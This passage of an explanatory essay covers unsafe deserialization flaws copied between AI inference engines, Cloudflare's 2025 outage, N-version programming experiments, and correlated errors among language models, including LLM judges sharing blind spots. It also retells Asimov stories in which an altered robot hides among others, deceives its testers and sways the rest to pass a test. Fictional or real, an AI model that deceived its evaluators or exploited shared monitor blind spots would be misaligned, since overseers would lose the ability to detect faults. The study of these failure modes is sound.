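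Some of the flaws also look less severe in the official records than in Oligo's report. Oligo calls all of them critical. GCVE (2024), a vulnerability database, lists the Llama Stack flaw at 6.3 out of 10, which counts as medium. Oligo gives Nvidia's flaw 9.3, but GCVE (2025) lists it at 8.8, with local access to the server required for an attack. The Modular flaw affects only people who turned on an experimental feature, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025). When the Llama Stack and Nvidia records came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used either flaw.

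Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them clearly on working AI servers. But ZeroMQ has many uses, and an open connection has this flaw only if the program behind it unpickles the data it receives.

Meta's repair is stronger than Nvidia's because it removed the ability to send instructions at all. Nvidia's requires the sender to have a secret key, which blocks outsiders but would not stop an intruder who had taken over a machine with the key. Nvidia's repair also covered only one part of TensorRT-LLM. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* describes a separate unsafe deserialization flaw in another part.

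SGLang's developers had the same problem repeatedly. In March 2026, CERT/CC published three flaws of this type, which the developers fixed in version 0.5.10. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described two more in May, and its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another in July. By then the developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack throughout the program, which should prevent more flaws of this type, but pickle was still the default.

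### Finding the copies

Developers who install a library as a separate package can get a repair by installing the new version. A copied file has to be repaired separately. If a programmer pastes a messaging file from vLLM into another engine, renames it and changes a few lines, a later repair to the original won't change the copy, and vLLM's developers may not know the copy exists.

Dependency lists, which name the packages a program installs, help find only some of these faults. Software can compare these lists with public vulnerability records and alert a company that installed vLLM. It would not flag the engine with the pasted file, because vLLM isn't on that engine's list.

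Searching the code itself works better for finding copies. An engineer can look for the risky function or for comments such as "Adapted from". However, a search for "pickle" would have missed one of the SGLang flaws from May 2026, because that code used a similar tool called dill. The search would also turn up many harmless uses that somebody has to check.

Similar flaws can also appear in code that nobody copied. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 688 AI software projects and 251 publicly known flaws, and found that similar flaws recur in projects with similar functions. They built a tool that starts from a known flaw and looks for similar ones elsewhere. In 20 projects it found more than 20 flaws, 11 of which had been acknowledged when the paper was published. The other reports may be unanswered or wrong, but 11 is still a good result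 for a search that started from public information.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the developers privately and gives them time to repair it before making it public. This worked well for Llama Stack. According to Cyber Florida's timeline, Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024 and Meta released a repair on 10 October.

Copied code makes this harder, because attackers can learn from the first published repair what to look for in other projects. The vLLM and Nvidia records came out about six months after Meta's. Even a warning about the right file may not be enough. In March, GitLab's *CVE-2024-11041* (2025) pointed to unsafe unpickling in one of vLLM's messaging files, and two months later GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) pointed to the same file.

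Ideally, the finder would trace every copy before telling all the developers at once, but tracing delays the first repair, and some developers may not answer. CERT/CC notified SGLang's maintainers of the May 2026 flaws on 2 April, got no reply, and published after 46 days without a patch. Publication at least let users know to restrict access to the affected servers.

### One file for Cloudflare's whole network

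Cloudflare's network receives requests on behalf of other companies' websites, blocks attacks and passes the rest on. A machine-learning model does part of this work by scoring each request on whether it seems to come from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its "features", the traits it uses to judge a request. Because bots change their tactics quickly, a database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on its network.

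On 18 November 2025, engineers were gradually changing the permissions on that database. The change let users see a second set of tables that had been hidden. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it now returned duplicates, and the file grew.

To save time, the bot software reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, and it normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have turned away real people.

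This explanation comes from the unusually detailed postmortem that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, well below the limit. Either the number of features more than tripled or the usual number was higher than 60.

The permission change worked as its engineers intended. The fault was in the query, whose author had assumed that only one database would ever be visible. As with the compiler fault that affected Claude, an improvement in one place exposed an old mistake in another. The limit of 200 was also sensible, but the software needed a rule for handling a file that exceeded it. It could have rejected the new file and kept the previous one, which was only five minutes old.

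The outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including the social network X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025). AI chatbots that relied on Cloudflare were among them. A chatbot's users could see an error page even while its model was working, because their requests never reached the model.

### Three hours of diagnosis and repair

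| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites begin to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an older file |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
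| 17:06 | All services work normally |

(The text of the postmortem puts the start at 11:20, its timeline at 11:28. Outside monitoring in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) saw failures from about 11:30, which fits the timeline better.)

Cloudflare knew within minutes that something was wrong but needed about two hours to become confident of the cause. The first symptoms appeared in Workers KV, a storage service that depended on the crashing software, so engineers began by trying to repair Workers KV.

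The network also kept recovering and failing again, which faulty software seldom does by itself. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. If a quarter of the database had them, each new file would have a 25% chance of being bad. About 40% of the time, the network would get three good files in a row and look healthy for 15 minutes.

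To Cloudflare's engineers, this looked like an attack that floods a network with traffic in waves. There had been several large attacks of that kind recently. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, then went down by coincidence, and some of the team suspected that an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

The repair was simple. Engineers stopped the production of new files, put an older good file in the queue and restarted the software. Some services took longer to recover because people who had been locked out all tried to log in at once. Cloudflare's debugging tools made the outage worse by using a lot of computing power to record the errors.

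Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, to add more switches for turning a feature off everywhere, and to review how its software responds to errors. The first promise addresses the cause most directly. Engineers had released the permission change in stages, but the file it altered went to every machine within minutes. Loading each new file on one test machine first would have delayed its release only slightly and probably stopped the faulty file.

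ThousandEyes' *Internet Report Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025* notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. This was 17 days after the November outage, too soon to judge such a broad set of repairs.

### Repairing copies and repairing a service

Cloudflare restored its customers' websites by replacing one file, and the customers didn't have to do anything. The unsafe message-handling code had been copied between projects, so each project had to write its own fix, and everyone who ran the software had to install it. Sarathi-Serve still had the flaw more than a year after Meta removed it from Llama Stack.

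The flawed engines, however, did not all stop working on the same morning, because an attacker has to find and reach each one. The flaw also causes no trouble until someone exploits it, so it could go unnoticed for a long time, whereas Cloudflare's fault set off an alarm in three minutes.

A shared service can still be the better choice. Suppose ten chatbot companies each run their own bot filter, and each filter is down for ten hours a year. If they all switch to a shared service that is down for three hours a year, every company has less downtime. But a hospital that pays for a second company's chatbot as a backup is less protected than it thinks. Separate filters would almost never be down at the same time, while an outage of the shared service takes down both chatbots, and the hospital may not know that both companies use it.

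A shared library falls between copied code and a shared service, since its developers can repair it once but users still have to install the new version. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined how programs load AI models from files, which can be as dangerous as unpickling a message. It found 533 unsafe paths. The loading function had no safeguard to turn on in 272 of them, and programmers had omitted or disabled one in the other 261. Making a few widely used functions safe by default could therefore protect many programs at once, though it would break some that depend on the unsafe behaviour.

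### What usually goes wrong in inference engines

Most faults in this kind of software are more ordinary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, took random samples of closed bug reports from five popular engines, including vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Llama.cpp. They removed reports that were not about bugs and spent more than 500 hours sorting the remaining 929 by symptom and cause. The reports go up to December 2024.

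| Type of cause | Share | Most common cause of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 41% | An algorithm implemented incorrectly |
| Environment | 29% | Code that does not suit a particular chip or platform |
| Configuration | 23% | Wrong settings or combinations of settings |
| Input and output | 4% | Text split into the wrong tokens |
| Resources | 4% | Memory allocated incorrectly |

Cloudflare's outage combined a change in one component with an unhandled error in another. Similar faults also occur in inference engines. Of roughly 1,050 causes in the sample of inference-engine bugs (some bugs had more than one), 98 were incompatibilities after a version change, and 37 were errors that the software did not handle properly.

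The study can't show how typical the ShadowMQ flaws are. None of its 28 detailed categories is about security, and people often report security flaws privately instead of in a public list of bugs. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found 85 cases of unsafe file deserialization among security problems that developers had reported, so the general mistake is not rare.

Liu and colleagues also found that the engines resemble one another, with correlations between any two engines above 0.9 for symptoms and above 0.5 for causes. The symptom correlation is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because crashes made up 65% of all symptoms. If one engine had the overall shares and another had the same share of crashes but the shares of the other five symptoms in reverse order, the correlation would still be 0.93. Even a true similarity would mean only that the engines have the same kinds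 of bug, not that they contain the same bug.

Studies rank the causes of bugs differently. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) found that the most common cause in vLLM, at 48% of bugs, was API misuse, meaning that programmers called a function incorrectly. Liu and colleagues attributed only about 7% of the bugs in their sample to this cause, but they studied more engines and used different categories, which may explain much of the gap.

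Crashes are probably overrepresented in any such sample, because people notice a crash but can easily blame a slightly worse answer on the model. *Ekka* (2026) therefore studied 70 issues in vLLM and SGLang, all of them cases in which the engine kept running but produced bad or inconsistent output. Mistakes in the engine's own logic were the most common cause, at 30.6%. Another 24.5% were in the specialised code that does the calculations on the chip, where an application developer would be unlikely to look.

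## Separately built programs and models that make the same mistakes

The unsafe inference engines shared a flaw partly because developers copied code, and OpenAI's models passed on their talk of goblins through training data. Programs can also make the same mistakes when nobody has copied anything.

Shared mistakes are a problem for N-version programming, a safeguard that Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Separate teams write several programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. That figure can be far too low if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

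### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to a single specification. Each program had to examine radar echoes and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, working out 240 other yes-or-no results along the way.

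The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

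The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

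The two universities are on opposite sides of the United States, but the distance did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. That angle is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but the students checked for only one of the two values. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs rounded their numbers, so the comparisons gave different results in borderline cases.

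The cosine mistake made each of the four programs fail at least 71 times, but it made two programs fail on the same input only eight times. Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. So counting identical mistakes in the code is a poor way to predict how often programs will fail together.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that, in a random group of three of these programs, at least two would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million. That failure rate is 19 times lower than the average for a single program, but more than 30 times higher than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

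### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of the method, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. In about 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said their own work at the University of California, Los Angeles, had given different results. In one experiment, only one identical pair turned up among 82 faults that programmers removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that the Los Angeles team had never tested whether the failures were independent. The cosine example supports their reply.

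The critics also objected that students had written small programs casually, with too little testing. But students had also written the Los Angeles programs, whose published failure rates were much higher. The critics' specification was longer, at 64 pages to six, largely because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. This left the programmers less room for the differences between programs that the method was meant to produce.

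The best reply came from another experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities, written with a method close to the one the critics recommended. It also rejected independence. (The argument went on anyway. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the matter debatable, and Lyu had been one of the critics.)

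Knight and Leveson seem to have had much the stronger argument, partly because their claims were narrow. They said that independence did not hold for this one problem, and that nobody should rely on N-version programming for extreme reliability. American regulators interpret their standard for critical aircraft systems as allowing no more than one failure in a billion flying hours. An engineer who reached that figure by multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities together could be wrong by a very large factor.

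### Why uneven difficulty is enough

By then there was already a theory of why separate programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers writing to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that would fail on input x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen program would fail on it.

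Now choose two programs separately. For a particular input, the choice of the first has no effect on the second, so the chance that both fail is

θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over all the inputs that the programs will meet. Writing E for an average, the result is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much it differs between inputs, is by definition

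Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

and rearranging gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. So if some inputs are harder than others, two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers worked separately.

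Suppose 99% of inputs are routine and nobody's program fails on them. The other 1% are awkward, and one program in ten fails on each. Then

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

Each program fails on 1,000 inputs in a million. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on 100. An input that makes the first program fail must be a difficult one, so the second has a one in ten chance of failing on it, rather than one in a thousand.

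A majority vote among three such programs fails on about 280 inputs in a million, which is still an improvement. But if 60% of programs fail on the awkward inputs, a vote among three fails on 65% of those inputs, and adding programs raises the failure rate further because most programs get those inputs wrong.

"Difficulty" here covers anything that raises θ. An input may be difficult because the mathematics is hard, a popular textbook contains a mistake, or the specification is ambiguous. The formula does not distinguish these causes, which need different repairs.

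### Methods that fail in different places

Littlewood and Miller later extended this work to programs produced by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that a program from each fails on the same input is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose each method has its own 1% of awkward inputs, with the same one-in-ten failure rate as before.

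| Awkward inputs the methods have in common | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All of them | 100 |
| Half of them | 50 |
| None | 0 |
| (Prediction from independence) | 1 |

An ultrasonic sensor could have helped the camera-guided robots that drove into glass doors. It detects glass well but can miss a soft curtain, which a camera sees easily, so the two would rarely miss the same obstacle. A robot with both would need to stop when either one detected an obstacle, because requiring both to detect it would make the robot miss glass and curtains alike.

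It is much harder to say what counts as a different method in software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 missile specification to AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools and 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, and 48 of these passed 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

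Using another programming language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in geometry, which doesn't depend on the language. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is half a unit above the midpoint between them, a circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 25.

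Knight and Leveson believed their specification had not caused the shared faults they described. Ron and colleagues found one ambiguity in it, about which of two angles to compare. The ambiguity matters because of the same rounding that caused trouble with the cosines. If a specification is ambiguous or wrong, every team starts from the same error, and writing more programs does not correct it.

Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence for N-version programming with agents, because voting in trios cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that one program, which a longer acceptance test would probably have rejected.

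### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

People also combine language models in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models, including 71 from one public leaderboard that were compared in every possible pair. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.

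These questions had four options, three of them wrong, so two models picking wrong options at random would agree one time in three. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, when two models were both wrong they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Random picking is a low bar, however. Wrong options are seldom equally tempting, because people who write tests include the answer you get by forgetting a minus sign. Suppose 75% of wrong answers go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the last. Two models with nothing in common except the question would then agree

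0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 60%

of the time. So the 60% shows that models converge on the same wrong answers, but not that they do so because of anything they share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores how hard the questions are.

Some pairs of models may share an origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Tempting wrong options cannot plausibly explain that much agreement. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, so a customer who chose them for variety might unknowingly have bought two nearly identical models.

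On the first leaderboard, models' accuracy predicted their agreement better than which company made them. In a regression, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 74% of the time, 14 points more than two average models. On the second leaderboard, the company and the underlying architecture each mattered about as much as accuracy. Besides the difficulty of the questions that strong models still get wrong, mistakes in the answer key may contribute to the higher agreement among accurate models. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake.

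The measure also leaves out how often both models fail. Imagine two pairs of models, in which every model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 10 | 90 |
| Same wrong answer | 6 | 54 |
| Agreement when both err | 60% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of questions at least one gets wrong | 3% | 49% |

The second model would be a good check on the first in pair 1 and a poor one in pair 2, even though the 60% figure is the same for both. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to the last row. It also uses the other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, which gives a fairer baseline than random picking.

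### When 67 models all fail

Even knowing exactly how often each pair of models fails together would not show how often a whole group does. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that all of them attempted. A standard statistical model, using the estimated correlation between each pair's errors, predicted 2.3%, or about eight problems.

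Comparing models in pairs can be misleading. In this example, three models take two tests of four questions each. The table lists the models that fail each question.

| Question | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | None |
| 2 | X | X and Y |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | Y and Z |

On both tests, each of the three models fails on two of the four questions, and each pair fails together on one, as would be expected if their failures were independent. But all three models fail together on one question in test A and on none in test B. Because the pairwise figures are identical, telling the tests apart requires counting the questions on which all three fail.

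For the prediction, Chen filled this gap by assuming that errors follow a smooth bell-shaped pattern. Real tests may also contain a few questions that every model gets wrong. These questions hardly affect the figure for any pair of models but account for most of the figure for a large group. Chen found that the prediction matched the result for two models but diverged further from it as the group grew.

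The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable kind of correlation, which made the joint failures look 32 times as common as predicted.

Some of the 17 may not be failures of the models. If the grading program rejects an unusual way of writing the right answer, or the answer key is wrong, all 67 models can be marked wrong on the same problem. An earlier version of the program misread long answers, and Chen had to correct it. The best single model also scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for 2026 models on school competition problems. Someone could check for grading errors in an afternoon by reading the 17 problems.

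Multiple-choice tests have the opposite fault and can hide joint failures. When 52 models answered 130 difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. This may only reflect lucky guesses. If 20 models knew nothing and picked from four options at random, they would all be wrong on only 0.3% of questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

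Shared mistakes limit how accurate a combination of models can be, because a vote cannot produce a right answer that none of the models gave. If all the models are wrong at once on 5.2% of questions, any method of choosing between their answers can be right on at most 94.8%.

### Models that grade other models

Many companies use one language model to mark the answers of another. If both make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. Models better than the judge lost marks, because the judge could not recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* quotes researchers who warn of "common blind-spots" when AI systems oversee one another.

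A panel of judges is one possible remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

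9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of this kind would never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge was right more often than the panel. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Some of these errors are debatable. The sentences come from a collection that researchers assembled to study disagreement, and a large minority of people disagreed with the majority on many of them. If all nine judges preferred the minority's reading, Kohli counted nine correlated errors. But the judges also shared a clear bias. "Contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of the pairs, yet it accounted for about half of the mistakes on pairs that all nine judges got wrong.

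### One applicant and 20 employers

If one employer's software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant can try elsewhere. Trying elsewhere is less likely to help if every employer uses the same model, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions scored by 20 language models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, all of them would reject a given applicant with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, they would choose the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

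Some of that 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, and a careful human recruiter would have rejected them too, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes. But it shows that the many different models in a market can still agree much more than their number suggests.

Monoculture also had benefits in the simulation. In a second version, 60 people competed for 30 jobs and each could take only one, so the number of people hired barely depended on the software. When all employers used the same model, the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose the job they liked best, so the people who found work were happier with it on average. Applicants also gained less by applying everywhere, which helps people who don't have time to apply for 30 jobs. Sending 30 applications instead of one made getting a job about seven times as likely when employers chose at random, but only about twice as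 likely when they all used one model.

The average leaves out the applicants who were not hired, and a shared mistake matters most to them. An applicant whom the model underrates because of an unusual career loses all 30 chances for the same reason. If employers made different mistakes, the mistaken rejections would be spread across more applicants.

Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Recent models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. No real employers took part, so it is unknown how much this happens in actual hiring.

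### Using different models

Changing the model reduces joint errors more than any other change researchers have compared. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They calculated how much a vote among three programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured how much of that improvement the vote achieved.

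| What differed between the three programs | Share of the possible gain when they were alike in this respect | When they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Asking the same model again in different words is therefore nearly useless as a second opinion. Even with different models, voting achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent, and five programs achieved no greater share of it than three. No combination beat the best single model, which was right on 98% of problems. The study left out the largest models, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

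For voting to help, the members of a group also have to be about equally good. On a difficult test, Chen tried all 455 trios from 15 models, and on average a trio's vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among six models of similar accuracy, a mixed trio's vote beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. A company could easily lose this gain by adding a cheap but weaker model for variety.

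Two programs can also be useful without a vote if the system stops when they disagree. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish railways did the same with signals in the Gothenburg area, where any disagreement turned the lights red. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a random pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, so comparing the two would have caught at least 98% of the average program's failures. This method requires a safe way to stop, such as holding a train at a red light, so it doesn't suit programs that must keep an aircraft flying.

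### Using different methods or asking people

Littlewood and Miller's argument suggests checking a system with a method that fails for different reasons. When a language model does long multiplication without tools, a calculator is a better check than another language model. Running a program catches some mistakes that reading it does not. There is little direct evidence of how much combining methods reduces joint errors, because most experiments vary the model, the language or the prompt but not the method. Knight and Leveson cite a 1988 study in which even extensive tests were unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

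Human checks look better in Kohli's data. Nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. But this comparison favours people, because the majority of the annotators defined the right answer. If most of them had made the same mistake, Kohli would have counted it as correct. People do make mistakes, including shared ones. The students of 1986 made some of the same errors as each other, and a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

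Accepting whatever the models agree on and sending the rest to a person saves on human review, but it misses the errors that all the models share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the other 681 would never have seen them. Checking a random tenth of the unanimous answers would turn up about three of the 29, enough to warn the company that unanimous answers can be wrong. The reviewer should answer before seeing the models' answers, since nine matching answers are hard to disagree with.

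## How fiction portrays faulty instructions and shared faults

In 1942, Isaac Asimov wrote about a robot caught between two rules, more than 80 years before Waymo's cars had to choose between waiting for a school bus and getting out of its way. Later writers described computers that disagree and fleets of machines that fail together. Some of these stories carefully explain a fault and its repair. Language models learn from text that includes these stories, and since 2025 researchers have been testing whether text about misbehaving machines makes the models misbehave.

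### A robot stuck between two rules

Asimov's robots obey Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. In "Runaround", the laws work more like opposing forces than the strict ranking their wording suggests, so a serious enough danger to the robot can cancel out a weak order.

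Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium for the equipment that protects their station from the sun. Donovan casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, without mentioning that their lives depend on it. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its drive to protect itself. There is also a danger near the pool that the engineers didn't know about. Hours later they find Speedy running in circles around the pool and talking nonsense.

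Powell works out that the order pulls Speedy towards the pool, while the danger pushes it back harder the closer it gets. At some distance the two are equal. Asimov gives no formula, but a simple one has the same effect:

push = s × h ÷ (1 + d)

Here s is the strength of the robot's self-protection, h is the danger at the pool and d is the distance from the pool in kilometres. In this example, h is 10, and s is 1 for an ordinary robot and 1.5 for Speedy. A firm order has a strength of 16 and a casual one has a strength of 12.

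| | Firm order (16) | Casual order (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot (push at the pool: 10) | Reaches the pool | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy (push at the pool: 15) | Reaches the pool | Stops 250 metres away |

Each change is harmless alone, as in the invented example of ChatGPT's reward signals. But the formula explains only the distance, because nothing in the balance makes Speedy run around the circle instead of standing still on it.

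The engineers first try to drive Speedy back by adding a chemical that makes the area more dangerous. Speedy retreats and settles into a new balance further out, just as doubling h in the formula moves the stopping point from 250 metres to 1.5 kilometres. Powell then walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law outweighs the other two. The engineers then send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get selenium no matter what, and it soon returns with some.

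The rescue ends the failure without removing its cause, much like a rollback. The firmer order properly fixes the problem for one errand, but Speedy could get stuck again the next time somebody gives a casual order near a hidden danger.

### One altered robot among 63

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers work briefly in radiation that is fairly safe for people but destroys robots, and their robots keep rushing in to save them. The manufacturer therefore supplies a few robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm a person but no longer requires them to rescue one. When a researcher loses his temper with one of these robots and tells it to get lost, it obeys by hiding among 62 identical-looking standard robots.

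Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, has to identify the altered robot, or the company may have to destroy all 63 robots. Interviews don't help, so she has a heavy weight fall towards a seated man, with a beam ready to knock it aside. A standard robot has to try to save him, while the altered one can stay where it is. All 63 rush forward. The altered law permits a rescue without requiring it, so the robot could pass the test by copying the others.

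Calvin next puts high-voltage cables between the robots and the man. A standard robot should still try to reach him, but the altered one now has a reason to protect itself. This time none of them moves. The altered robot has persuaded the others that they would die before reaching the man, and could then save nobody else. Calvin is looking for the robot that behaves differently, much as engineers look for the one that disagrees when they compare separately built programs, but the test fails because the altered robot has influenced all the others.

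The test that works depends on what the robots know rather than which law they follow. Calvin tells the robots that deadly gamma rays lie between them and the man, but the radiation is harmless infrared. Only the altered robot has learned from physicists how to tell infrared from gamma rays. It alone gets up, forgetting that the others believe the danger is real.

Calvin's test looks for a difference that the robot doesn't know it is revealing, which is a sound way to test a system that may be trying to pass. But Calvin was lucky that the altered robot had also been trained differently, because two robots that differed only in the First Law would have passed or failed the test together.

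Asimov came closer to ordinary debugging in "Catch That Rabbit" (1944). A mining robot that directs six smaller ones stops producing ore when nobody is watching, and cannot remember why. Powell and Donovan observe it secretly and find that it fails in emergencies, when it has to direct all six at once. Powell shoots one of the six and the robot recovers. This is in effect an ablation, and it identifies the cause as the demand of directing all six.

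### HAL and its twin

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL predicts that a part of the antenna system will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts bring the part inside, test it and find nothing wrong. Mission Control reports that, according to a twin computer on Earth, HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the part back to see whether it fails.

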